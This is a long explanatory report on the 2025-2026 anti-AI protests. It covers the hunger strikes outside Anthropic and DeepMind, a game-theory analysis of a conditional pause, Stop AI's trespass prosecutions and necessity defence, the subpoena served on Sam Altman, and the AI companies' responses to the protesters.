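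Trazzi (2025) said in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, an essay based on an interview, that he did not believe current systems could directly cause a catastrophe. Like PauseAI and Stop AI, he was most afraid of AI that could automate its own research, which he thought would more likely than not arrive before 2030. He imagined this AI leading to a system vastly better than any person at engineering viruses.

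Sheremet came from Amsterdam and joined on the third day, 7 September. He had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis because he decided the main problem was not technical. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*, that "the main problem [is] that there's companies trying, as fast as possible," to build human-level AI. He had co-founded a campaign group called Together Against AI. Unlike Reichstadter, he set a limit in advance, saying he would stay one to three weeks unless Google acted.

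Trazzi ended his strike first. He fainted, two doctors advised him to stop, and on 11 September, his seventh day, he announced that he had stopped. Sheremet was still on strike on 13 September, when a reporter from The San Francisco Standard listened to him and Reichstadter encourage each other over a video call. If Sheremet kept to the limit he had set himself, he finished by 28 September, shortly before Reichstadter did.

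### The promise that Trazzi wanted

Trazzi told Waite that he had looked for something that would make the world better but that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. He settled on a conditional pause. In his opening statement, reproduced in Remmelt's *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (2025), he asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so". In an open letter to Hassabis a few days later, he specified that this condition covered companies in both the West and China.

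He sometimes asked for less than he did in the letter. He told Business Insider that he wanted Hassabis to promise not to *release* any more frontier models if the other companies stopped releasing theirs. That would keep new models away from criminals, but DeepMind could still train better ones in private, including models that automate AI research. Those frightened him most, so the demand in the letter is the one that matches his argument.

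A simple game between two companies, each of which must either halt or keep building, shows how the promise would work. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better for the company that gets it.

| | B halts | B keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A keeps building | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Both companies would prefer a joint halt (3 points each) to a race (1 point each), because a race is dangerous for everyone. But each would most like to build while the other halts, and would least like to halt alone. Whatever company B does, company A scores one more point by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

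Now suppose A promises to halt if B makes the same promise. If B refuses, A keeps building and scores 1, as it would have without the promise. If B accepts and both keep their word, each scores 3. Reichstadter's first demand was for Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did, which would have left it with a score of 0 if they kept building.

Only a company that prefers a joint halt to a race loses nothing by making the promise. An executive might expect to win the race, or might think the danger small and the benefits huge. Amodei has predicted that human-level AI could relieve mass poverty and cure most mental illness, as Wilkins noted, and anyone who expects that would give up a lot by halting. Such an executive has an honest reason to refuse Trazzi, but can't keep claiming to build AI only because competitors do.

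The promise is also much easier to make than to keep. Once both companies have halted, A can score 4 by secretly training a new model, leaving B with 0. B can anticipate this and has the same temptation. A promise between two companies that cannot check on each other therefore changes little.

Verification makes cheating less attractive. Suppose B has a probability *p* of catching A in time, and that when it does, B starts building again and both return to a score of 1. Cheating then earns A 4 − 3*p* on average, against 3 for honest halting, so A gains by cheating only if *p* is below one third, and inspectors would not have to be perfect to deter it. But the answer depends heavily on the size of the prize, which the companies themselves describe as enormous. If being the only company at the frontier were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would earn 10 − 9*p* on average, and the chance of getting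 caught would have to be above about 78% to make cheating worse than halting.

The protesters would object to the 4 in the table, with some reason. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a company that builds one alone dies with everybody else and gains nothing. A company that was sure of this would not cheat, and would hardly need its rivals' promises before it stopped. The realistic case is harder, because the companies disagree about the danger, or each trusts itself with the technology more than it trusts the others. Then even a company with good intentions has to worry about a rival that is less afraid.

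Because the promise to halt depends on all the companies, a single refusal, from xAI or a Chinese developer, for example, releases everybody. That makes the promise safe for each company to give, but also makes it unlikely that anyone will ever have to act on it. It is also unclear when the duty to halt would begin. If it begins when the others *agree* to halt, DeepMind might stop while they delayed. If it begins when they actually halt, everyone can wait for someone else to go first. A common starting date would solve this, but somebody would have to negotiate it.

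Mikhail Samin, who shared the strikers' fears about AI but opposed the strikes, thought the companies were extremely unlikely to all agree unless the American government told them to. He suggested asking the executives to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Another sceptic of the strikes replied that Trazzi's demand was clever because such an agreement was so unlikely, which meant DeepMind would give up almost nothing by accepting the demand, while those who wanted a pause would gain a publicity victory.

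Both points seem right. Trazzi did not think the statement would stop anything by itself. He described it to Waite as a first step towards a coordinated halt, ideally under an international agreement, and complained that many people thought he meant development must stop tomorrow. Such an agreement could provide the inspectors that the companies lack, and governments would find it easier to negotiate if the companies had already said publicly that they would accept it. Trazzi told Business Insider that if enough leaders said it, global coordination would follow, which leaves out most of the difficulty. Samin's version is more direct, but it would require an executive to lobby for a law against his own product, and Hassabis was much less likely to do that within a couple of weeks.

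### Why build it at all?

All three strikers relied on what the executives had said themselves. Hassabis and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Sheremet told Waite, "I think it's important that if you say something like that, your actions match." He somewhat overstated the case when he claimed that Hassabis had said everyone might die because of DeepMind's technology, since the statement does not mention any company, though DeepMind builds the technology it is about. The Telegraph, quoted in Murrell's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025), similarly observed that the same leaders had moved to invest hundreds of billions in new models while warning about them. Anthropic had just raised some $13 billion.

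Reichstadter also raised the issue of consent, telling Wilkins that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". His accusation that Anthropic had failed to make sure society understood the risk was less fair. In May Amodei had warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and on 27 August, days before the strike, Anthropic had published a report on criminals who had used its Claude models in a hacking and extortion campaign against 17 organisations. Anthropic could plausibly say that it had been frank. The stronger complaint is that it carried on with its work despite the risks it had described.

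The companies usually reply that if one of them stopped alone, other developers would continue, some with less interest in safety, and the least careful people would then have the most capable systems. They argue that it is better for cautious companies to stay at the frontier, where they can study dangerous models directly, show that safeguards are practical and have some influence over laws and industry habits. Someone can believe all of this and still sign a warning about extinction without contradiction.

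The strikers could dispute the reply's assumptions that a cautious company is more cautious in practice as well as in reputation, and that it does not speed up the race by entering it. Every strong new model from Anthropic gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry, so the company may be adding to the pressure it cites as its excuse. It is hard to measure whether this effect outweighs the good the company does.

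The reply also assumes that the others will not stop, and Trazzi's demand targeted this assumption. If DeepMind keeps going only because of competition, Hassabis should be willing to say that it would stop if its competitors did. A refusal would suggest other reasons, such as money, scientific prestige or a sincere belief that the benefits outweigh the danger. Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic stop work was much easier for the company to answer, because the standard reply addresses it directly. His call for Anthropic to use its influence to bring about a global halt was harder to dismiss.

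Reichstadter's fallback was more than a gesture because even a good answer about competition leaves out consent. The argument that "someone worse would do it" may show that a company makes things less dangerous than they would otherwise be, but it doesn't establish who gave the company permission to decide how much danger other people should live with. Reichstadter wanted Amodei to try to explain that to someone affected by the decision.

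### Silence, a letter and some conversations

Neither company replied immediately when Business Insider asked for comment in the first week. Two weeks in, Anthropic had still not publicly responded to Reichstadter. Trazzi had guessed that Anthropic's leaders were far more likely than OpenAI's to meet a hunger striker, but there is no sign that Amodei did. Mox, whose team helped Trazzi make a documentary about the strikes, advertised the premiere with an invitation that listed press coverage, the support of DeepMind employees and a public response that the protest had "forced" from Google DeepMind. The invitation did not mention a meeting with either chief executive or any response from Anthropic, and the organisers would surely have included those if they had got them.

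Hassabis probably learned what Trazzi wanted. Trazzi said in posts on X, summarised by Waite, that a close colleague had passed his letter to Hassabis and that "we can assume he's now read it". Trazzi did not get the promise during the strike, though both Hassabis and Amodei have since had to say publicly what they think of pausing.

Employees were easier to reach than executives. Some researchers from DeepMind and Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, though many more employees walked past looking at the ground. During Waite's interview, one part-time researcher came out to ask about the protest and said he thought the discussion was important. Trazzi said he had support from staff at Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony, and he reportedly also talked with David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

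It is unclear how much this sympathy mattered. Samin pointed out that some DeepMind employees already thought AI might well kill everyone and still worked there, though he conceded that a strike might prompt them to raise the subject with colleagues. In San Francisco, Reichstadter was looking for similar allies at Anthropic, but whether he found them is not public. He told Sheremet the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, then said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

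The strikes reached some people whom earlier protests had missed. Adil, a 28-year-old student who passed Google's London office every day, told Waite that he had never seen anyone protesting in front of Google or Facebook, and that he found the hunger strike shocking and interesting. PauseAI had held its mock trial in the same neighbourhood about ten weeks earlier, but a crowd that leaves after a couple of hours is easier to miss than a man who sits in the same place all week.

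### Was a hunger strike the right method?

Many of the sharpest critics agreed with the strikers about AI. One reader at the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* also appeared, wrote that a hunger strike can do two things, get attention and coerce somebody. He thought Reichstadter's strike could not coerce Anthropic and was unlikely to win attention from anyone who did not already agree with him, so it would mainly harm Reichstadter and anyone who copied him. He considered it closer to self-harm than to legitimate protest and reported the post to the forum's moderators so that fewer people would see it.

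Samin was gentler, respecting the strikers' courage but wishing they had not started. He argued that a hunger strike can be powerful if the demand is just and the target must either give in or look like a villain, but he thought no AI company would halt its main work because a few outsiders had stopped eating. He also argued that the public can see from a fast how frightened the striker is, but not why the fear is justified, when people need to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and their reasons. He worried most about the danger to the strikers, and wrote that the movement did not need martyrs and could make better use of people who were alive and thinking clearly.

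Trazzi answered that this applied mainly to Reichstadter. He said he had not tried to make Hassabis a villain and was asking for something reasonable given Hassabis's own statements. Samin replied that a hunger strike was then the wrong tool. Another participant wondered whether any protest avoids implying that its target is doing wrong. But Samin's distinction is a good one. A rally against a decision blames the company for the decision, while a hunger strike also makes the company appear responsible for suffering that the striker chose and can end. An executive might reasonably refuse to give in to that kind of pressure even when the request is decent, because people with worse requests can use the same tactic.

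How coercive the strikes were depends on how far the men were prepared to go. Sheremet had announced a limit and Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to, so neither was threatening to die unless DeepMind gave way, and the London strikes have to be judged as publicity. One critic argued that a company can simply wait if a striker isn't willing to die, and that if he does die, the movement loses someone useful and the company should still not yield. Reichstadter's strike had no end date and came closer to a threat, but he had asked for a conversation, which Amodei could easily have granted.

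The strikes drew more publicity than the sceptics expected. Within days Trazzi had appeared in two Business Insider pieces and given three interviews in 24 hours, and coverage by Sky News, The Telegraph, Le Monde and The Verge followed. Samin had said he would change his mind to some extent if a good message went viral in the United States. At least one small piece of evidence supports his worry about the message. The strike brought Murrell to the subject but did not persuade her about extinction. After reading The Telegraph's report, she noted that experts doubted AI would wipe us out and suggested that biased systems, job losses and surveillance might be better reasons to protest.

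Another forum reader thought that effective altruists were too quick to dismiss protest. He had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and put the chance that they work at about 90%. But he was very uncertain about hunger strikes, because the evidence might not apply to them. That caution seems right, since a hunger strike, unlike a large march, shows only that a few people care strongly.

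The critics had the stronger argument about the danger. Trazzi had said that he was looking after his health, that medics were nearby and that strikes of this length were relatively safe. A few days later he fainted. He then responded sensibly, which also counts against the suspicion that he was reckless with his life.

The two sides disagreed most about imitation, because the strikers wanted part of what the critics feared. Reichstadter's strike had inspired Trazzi's, and Trazzi's had brought Sheremet from Amsterdam. *Samuel Shadrach Interviewed* features Shadrach on the eighth day of another hunger strike. When Waite asked whether more people might risk their bodies or their freedom, Trazzi said, "That's the goal." One critic feared that people who were already suicidal might follow the strikers' example and take the cause as a justification. None of the replies addressed that risk, and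 a movement that tells people they have only a few years left to prevent extinction ought to take it seriously.

Trazzi had predicted that the London strike would do more good than harm, and had told Samin that he would be happy to look back on the argument at the end of the year. On 8 January 2026, in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) offered his 22-minute documentary as the best follow-up he could give. The film is a weak test of his prediction because he was one of the strikers.

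## The prosecutions, the subpoena to Sam Altman and the November 2025 threat

While Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic in September 2025, he was awaiting trial over the blockades at OpenAI. Stop AI's members wanted the trial because they hoped to ask a jury whether the danger of AI had justified breaking the law and to question Altman under oath. Only one defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, faced a jury, which convicted her in June 2026. By then Kirchner had been missing for more than six months, and the police suspected him of threatening to attack OpenAI's staff.

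### The charges

Prosecutors in San Francisco charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours. The case against Kirchner and Reichstadter began with the blockades of autumn 2024, while Kaufmyn's concerned only the chained door on 22 February 2025. Police had also detained Derek Allen at that door, but KQED did not list him among the defendants.

The San Francisco District Attorney published the exact counts against Kaufmyn, which come from four sections of the California Penal Code.

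| Section | Offence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 602(k) | Trespass with intent to interfere with a business | Entering land in order to obstruct a lawful business there |
| 602.1(a) | Interfering with a business | Obstructing a business that is open to the public and refusing to leave when asked |
| 407 | Unlawful assembly | Two or more people gathering to do something unlawful, or something lawful in a violent or tumultuous way |
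| 409 | Refusal to disperse | Staying at a riot or an unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave |

Prosecutors called the last offence refusing to disperse at a riot, which sounds much worse than what happened. By their own account, people sat in front of a door, and Section 409 also applies to unlawful assemblies.

The three defendants readily admitted to KQED that they had obstructed OpenAI's business, so the main question for a jury would be whether the law excused them. They had gone to court to draw attention to their cause.

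Kirchner and Reichstadter had expected a trial on 6 January 2025. According to Levy, the court set a new date of 5 December at a hearing on 21 November, then postponed the trial again to 29 January 2026.

### The necessity defence in California

California's necessity defence comes from court decisions, not from a statute. The state's standard jury instruction on the subject, CALCRIM No. 3403, has six requirements:

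1. The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed the same in her circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

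Prosecutors normally have to prove everything beyond reasonable doubt, but for this defence the defendant has to prove that each of the six points is more likely than not to be true. A judge does not have to let the jury consider the defence unless there is substantial evidence for each point.

Stop AI could easily meet two of the requirements. The defendants had not built the technology they feared, and if jurors believed that OpenAI might cause human extinction, a padlock on its door was a trivial danger by comparison, even with the risk of fire.

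There was little doubt that the defendants were sincere. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail. But the necessity defence requires them to have believed that the blockade was necessary to prevent the harm, not only that the harm was coming. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world". A prosecutor could argue that someone who blocks a door for attention does not expect the blockade itself to save anyone. The defence could answer that the group expected to stop OpenAI by getting attention, though that makes the connection between the blockade and preventing the harm much less direct.

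Stop AI's members often cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance that the kinds of AI under development could wipe out humanity, and Altman himself had signed a warning about extinction. These warnings helped show that the members' fear was reasonable, but a reasonable person could believe them and still not see why it was necessary to lock the front door of an empty office on a Saturday.

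The need for an emergency was a bigger problem. Courts usually expect the harm to be imminent, and even Kaufmyn's forecast ran to years. Reichstadter gave his best answer in a December 2025 post on X, saying that nobody knew which day would be the last chance to act. This is a serious point, because the time to prevent a disaster can run out long before the disaster arrives. But the argument applies equally well on every day until AI companies stop, so it would excuse an unlimited number of blockades.

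The hardest requirement to meet was probably that there be no adequate legal alternative. Police at the scene had offered Kaufmyn the public pavement as a place to protest, and Stop AI had itself held lawful rallies. The defendants could say that lawful protest had not worked, but failing to persuade anyone so far does not make it inadequate.

Older cases were also against them. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled on protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over American policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity could never excuse indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law other than the one being protested, partly because Congress can always change the policy. The ruling does not bind California's state courts, but Stop AI's blockades fit the description because the group does not object to trespass law.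 In *People v. Garziano* (1991), a California appeals court refused the necessity defence to anti-abortion protesters because abortion was legal. OpenAI's work was also legal, although it lacked the constitutional protection that abortion then had.

A jury can still acquit any defendant, and even an unsuccessful defence may let an expert explain the danger in open court. Stop AI said the trial would be the first in which a jury considered the threat of extinction from AI.

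### The subpoena on stage

On 3 November 2025 Altman was on stage with Golden State Warriors coach Steve Kerr at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco when a man came up to serve Altman with a subpoena, an order to testify in court. A security official took the papers before Altman could, and the man left under escort while the audience jeered. The subpoena was still valid, according to The Daily Beast, because in California a person can be served without physically accepting the papers.

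The man who served Sam Altman with a subpoena onstage was an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. The office said Altman was a potential witness in a criminal case and that its investigators had already tried to reach him at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*.

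The defence wanted Altman's testimony to support its claim of necessity. Kaufmyn cited his remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". Hearsay rules generally bar lawyers from using statements made outside court to prove that those statements are true, but the defence could use such remarks to show what Kaufmyn had heard and why she was afraid. If Altman testified, its lawyers could ask him directly whether he thought his company's work might kill everyone.

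He had told the audience that same evening that AI was unusual because "it could go really wrong", and people laughed, according to Gazetteer SF's *A table divided*.

However, Altman might not have helped the defence much. Reichstadter wanted him to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity", but he would more likely have defended OpenAI's approach to safety, as he had to the students in London in 2023. Jurors might have found that reassuring. He would also have had nothing useful to say about whether Kaufmyn had a lawful alternative, which was the weakest part of her case. His evidence might have helped on the size of the danger, but the defence could call independent experts for that.

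Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial, KQED reported. One of the lawyers, Gabriel Bronshteyn, declined to comment, and OpenAI did not respond.

A court quashed (cancelled) the defendants' subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Members of the group blamed Kirchner, who had missed the November hearing on the subpoena. Gazetteer SF did not give a reason, so this explanation comes only from the members. Hall called the loss "definitely a heavy blow", according to an SFGATE report repeated in Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Kaufmyn said before her trial that she hoped to reissue the subpoena. There is no sign that Altman ever testified.

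Even so, the subpoena got further with Altman than Reichstadter's fast had with Amodei, because Altman had to send lawyers to court.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

When Kirchner missed his hearing on 21 November, Evangelista issued a bench warrant, an order for the police to arrest someone who has failed to appear in court. The same day, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of threats that the authorities believed Kirchner had made.

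Kirchner had fallen out with the rest of Stop AI the previous weekend. Hall, the group's new leader, said they had argued about the wording of messages for a demonstration, and that Kirchner later demanded access to the group's money and punched him in the head when he refused. By Hall's account, Kirchner apologised the next day but said he had given up on nonviolence. Members told the police they were worried, without result. Early on Friday 21 November, Kirchner announced on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. When he did not come to court, members went to his apartment in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty.

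OpenAI told its staff it had information that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to its employees. Wilkins reported in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that the company also said he had been at its San Francisco offices before.

Stop AI published its own statement on 22 November. It said that Kirchner had assaulted a member, and that because of the assault and things he had said, the group feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group thought he might also be a danger to himself, and said it still cared about him. It had warned the security teams of the major American companies trying to build superintelligence, but was "unaware of any specific threat", according to the text in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

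The police were more definite. In early December they warned that Kirchner, who was 27, might be armed and dangerous, and Techdirt quoted a report in The San Francisco Standard that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He’s Armed* described an alleged threat to shoot and kill employees. The police may have known something that Stop AI did not, or Kirchner may have said something vague that became more specific as people repeated it. No court has tested these allegations. The bench warrant was for missing the hearing, and none of the reports links Kirchner to an attack on anyone at OpenAI.

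Kirchner's former colleagues seemed at least as worried about him as about OpenAI. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, wrote that Kirchner had left his laptop and phone behind, and added, "I hope he's alive." Hall spent two and a half weeks searching the hills and alleys of the Bay Area for him. Nobody in the group had seen him since he vanished, and at a press conference before her trial in 2026, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch.

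### What the groups said about violence

PauseAI disavowed Kirchner. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said the group's protesters stood in one place and perhaps gave speeches, but did not block streets or stop people going to work. PauseAI counts property damage as violence, a wider definition than many protest movements use. It had objected to Kirchner's methods long before anyone accused him of a threat, so it had little to change after the lockdown.

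Stop AI had more to explain, since Kirchner was one of its founders. Its conduct was still good evidence that it was sincere about nonviolence, because a group that privately welcomed threats would have kept quiet. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, told the police, warned the companies it wanted to close, and published an account that was bound to damage its reputation just before its trial began.

Some critics blamed the message rather than Kirchner. Techdirt's headline called the case a wake-up call about "doomer" rhetoric, and Wilkins thought it was perhaps only a matter of time before heated language about AI led to something like this. The critics have a point, since people who knew Kirchner said he seemed to be suffering under the belief that AI would soon kill everyone, including his sister. Anyone who tells frightened young people that the world has one to three years left should expect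 some of them to take it badly. But one man's crisis is weak evidence about a movement, and a warning may be true even if it distresses people, as warnings about nuclear war have.

Stop AI's necessity defence raises the awkward question of why, if imminent extinction excuses chaining a door, it would not excuse something worse. The defence's six requirements provide part of the answer. Someone who shot an engineer would still have had lawful alternatives, and could not reasonably think the killing necessary to prevent extinction, because it would not stop OpenAI, let alone Google or a Chinese developer. Nearly the same reasons make the defence so weak for the blockades. But a padlock does little harm if the person who used it turns out to be wrong, and most people will forgive such a mistake. Stop AI can answer the objection as long as it insists on nonviolence for its own sake and not only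 because violence would fail.

### Reichstadter's arrest in December

A judge had barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest. On Wednesday 3 December he posted on X that he planned to continue protesting there, and on Thursday police arrested him outside the headquarters for allegedly breaking the order. He was in the county jail without bond on Friday, the day the trial had been due to start.

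Turning up was in keeping with the group's original plan, but once a judge had ordered Reichstadter to stay away, that alone was enough to put him in jail.

He was free again by the time Kaufmyn's trial began, and spoke beside her on the steps of City Hall, at times close to tears. Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with Stop AI, although the group says it removed him in 2025.

### Kaufmyn's trial

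About 20 members of Stop AI, most of them in red, attended that press conference. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn pointed out that the court had told her the date only the Thursday before, which left little time for publicity. The defendants had gone to court mainly to be heard, but few reporters came to the trial, even though the on-stage subpoena for it had made national news.

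The judge had not yet said whether the jury could consider a necessity defense. Kaufmyn thought the trial would take about ten days if he allowed it and less if he did not. She faced up to a year in jail but guessed she would get about 30 days, and said she was not worried.

Judge Michael Begert let the jury hear from Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, as an expert witness for the defence. Russell testified about how hard it would be to guarantee the safety of future AI systems, and argued that companies should have to give rigorous guarantees before developing more capable ones. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reported that Kaufmyn argued necessity and that the jury rejected it, which suggests Begert allowed the defence. But neither the District Attorney's announcement of the verdict nor Gazetteer SF's account mentions an instruction on necessity, so it is unclear whether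 the jurors weighed all six requirements or had to set Russell's evidence aside.

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. She was surprised, given Russell's testimony, and said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". She also described a wave of grief because her peers did not understand the danger. But the jurors could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still convicted her. He supported her fear and her demand for safety guarantees, but that did not show she had to stay in front of a chained door when the pavement was a few feet away.

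Russell said afterwards that Kaufmyn had stood up for her beliefs and was being punished for it, and that it was more unreasonable to let private companies create such risks for profit. David Krueger, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, suggested that people might one day see her as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison is inexact, since Parks broke the segregation rules she was protesting against, while Kaufmyn broke a trespass law that she presumably does not object to. This is the distinction in *Schoon* that worked against her.

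### The sentence and the other two cases

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn in June 2026 to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve only seven because each day inside counted as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Begert had dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Mishaan may have meant that Section 602.1 exempts constitutionally protected activity. The dismissal would leave three of the four convictions standing.

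The order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters may matter more to her than the week in jail, because it bars her from the pavement where the police had said she could protest and where others still can. Mishaan said she would challenge the order at the next court date. Reports of the sentence mention no appeal against the conviction.

Kaufmyn, by then 69, went to jail on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* noted that others had described hers as the first jail sentence linked to an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had been held in a cell the previous December, but only while awaiting trial.

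Reichstadter and Kirchner had still not stood trial when Begert sentenced her, more than 17 months after the trial date that Stop AI first announced for them. The warrant for Kirchner dated from the hearing he missed. If Reichstadter's case reaches a jury, he will have the same difficulties with the necessity defense that she had, and he will have to explain more blockades.

Kaufmyn said she would keep organising, and that she and her colleagues were already shifting their focus from the AI companies to City Hall. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she said of the city's legislators. She was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, the president of the board of supervisors, whom she knew from her years at City College.

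## What executives were asked for and how the companies answered

By the time Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026, protesters had been making demands of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis for more than three years. These are the main demands from 2023 to 2025, with a rough judgement of what the company would have had to give up by agreeing and where each demand stood about a year later.

| Date | Company | Executive addressed | Demand | Cost of agreeing | Reply | A year later |
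|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind | None by name | A moratorium on AGI or on models beyond GPT-4 | Very high | None on record | Still building; Google had signed the Seoul pledges |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Altman | Stop until alignment is solved | Very high | A short talk outside a lecture hall | Still building; OpenAI had signed the Seoul pledges |
| February 2024 | OpenAI | None by name | End work for the Pentagon; stop developing AGI | Moderate; very high | None on record | More national security work |
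| September 2024 to February 2025 | OpenAI | None by name | Close the company | Total | Police; no comment | Still open; no defendant yet tried |
| June to August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Hassabis | Define deployment, publish a timeline for safety reports, name testers | Low | A general statement, then testers' names through TIME | Fuller reports; no known timeline |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Amodei | Stop, or explain himself in person | Very high; about an hour | None on record | No known meeting; an essay calling for a slower pace |
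| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Hassabis | Promise to halt if every rival agreed to | Low unless the rivals agreed | No promise | He had told a journalist he would probably support a collective pause |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Altman | Testify in court | A day or so, and some legal risk | Lawyers contested the subpoena | No testimony |

### Who got an answer

No company agreed to stop building. Most did not reply to the demand, though Altman discussed it with the students in 2023 and explained why he meant to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason not to answer. They exist mainly to build frontier models, so agreeing would have ended most of their business, and a public refusal would have given the protesters publicity.

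Demands that were easy to meet did a little better, but companies did not always meet them promptly. Amodei could have met Reichstadter in an hour but did not. Google could have named the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately but took months. Releasing those names is the clearest concession in the table, though it was only part of what PauseAI wanted.

When a company answered a demand, the demand had usually come through someone other than a protester. Google gave its answers about Gemini to the Islington Tribune and TIME. Altman's lawyers acted on a subpoena because ignoring one can be contempt of court. Hassabis gave his opinion of a collective pause to a television interviewer. The exception was at UCL, where Altman talked with protesters directly after coming out of the building they were standing beside.

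That week in 2023 is also the only time any of the three chief executives is known to have met protesters. None has publicly answered a protest letter. Reichstadter wrote to Amodei, and Trazzi and the lawmakers each wrote to Hassabis. Only a company spokesperson responded to the lawmakers. The executives may have written back privately, though the activists would have had little reason to keep that secret. When about 400 people marched to the San Francisco offices of all three companies on 11 July 2026, Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reported that the companies had still not responded directly to the organisers.

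### How the companies differed

OpenAI relied most on the police and the courts. Google DeepMind relied on press statements. Google was the only one of the three companies to deny the protesters' accusation outright, saying it had kept the Seoul commitments. Anthropic has made no known public response to Reichstadter.

These differences probably reflect the protesters' choices more than differences between the companies. Nobody in the table chained Google DeepMind's doors or accused Anthropic of breaking a written pledge on testing, so the table doesn't show how either company would have responded. Anthropic's later record suggests that it would not have been much gentler than OpenAI. About a hundred people protested outside its headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, according to Digital Journal's *We don’t want to die* (2026). Katsuyama's *Anthropic's Wall Street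 debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026) reports that police arrested some of them.

### Hassabis on a collective pause

Hassabis has come closest to saying what the protesters wanted. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to do the same. "I think so," he replied. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, reproduces the exchange and his explanation that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI drew near.

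The condition in Chang's question is almost the same as the one Trazzi had set outside DeepMind four months earlier. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say that DeepMind would halt, but Hassabis said only that he would probably argue for a general halt. He made no promise on behalf of DeepMind or its owner, Google, which would presumably have to approve one. His answer does meet PauseAI's easier request from October 2023, that executives support a pause in principle.

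Trazzi's new group, Stop the AI Race, mentions the answer on its website but still wants more. Its single demand is that the chief executive of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing frontier development if all the others "credibly" do the same. Adding "credibly" improves on the 2025 version, because it would release a company from its commitment if a rival only pretended to stop.

Hassabis also told Semafor in the same week that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (Albergotti 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He was talking about progress slowed by shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory, not a deliberate slowdown.

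In July 2026 Demis Hassabis published a plan for an American-led watchdog after months of privately briefing the Trump administration, other laboratories and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would write tests for frontier models and help federal agencies run some of them. It could do some of the checking that a conditional pause needs, but testing models is different from stopping work on them. Google did not slow its releases, and brought out four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is consistent with what Hassabis said at Davos. His statement was conditional, and it required little of Google while its rivals had not all stopped.

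### Amodei on slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, and had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". This sounds rather like a description of the protesters, but he did not name any group.

On 12 September he called for a slowdown himself. Companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on safety can keep up. He proposed three steps:

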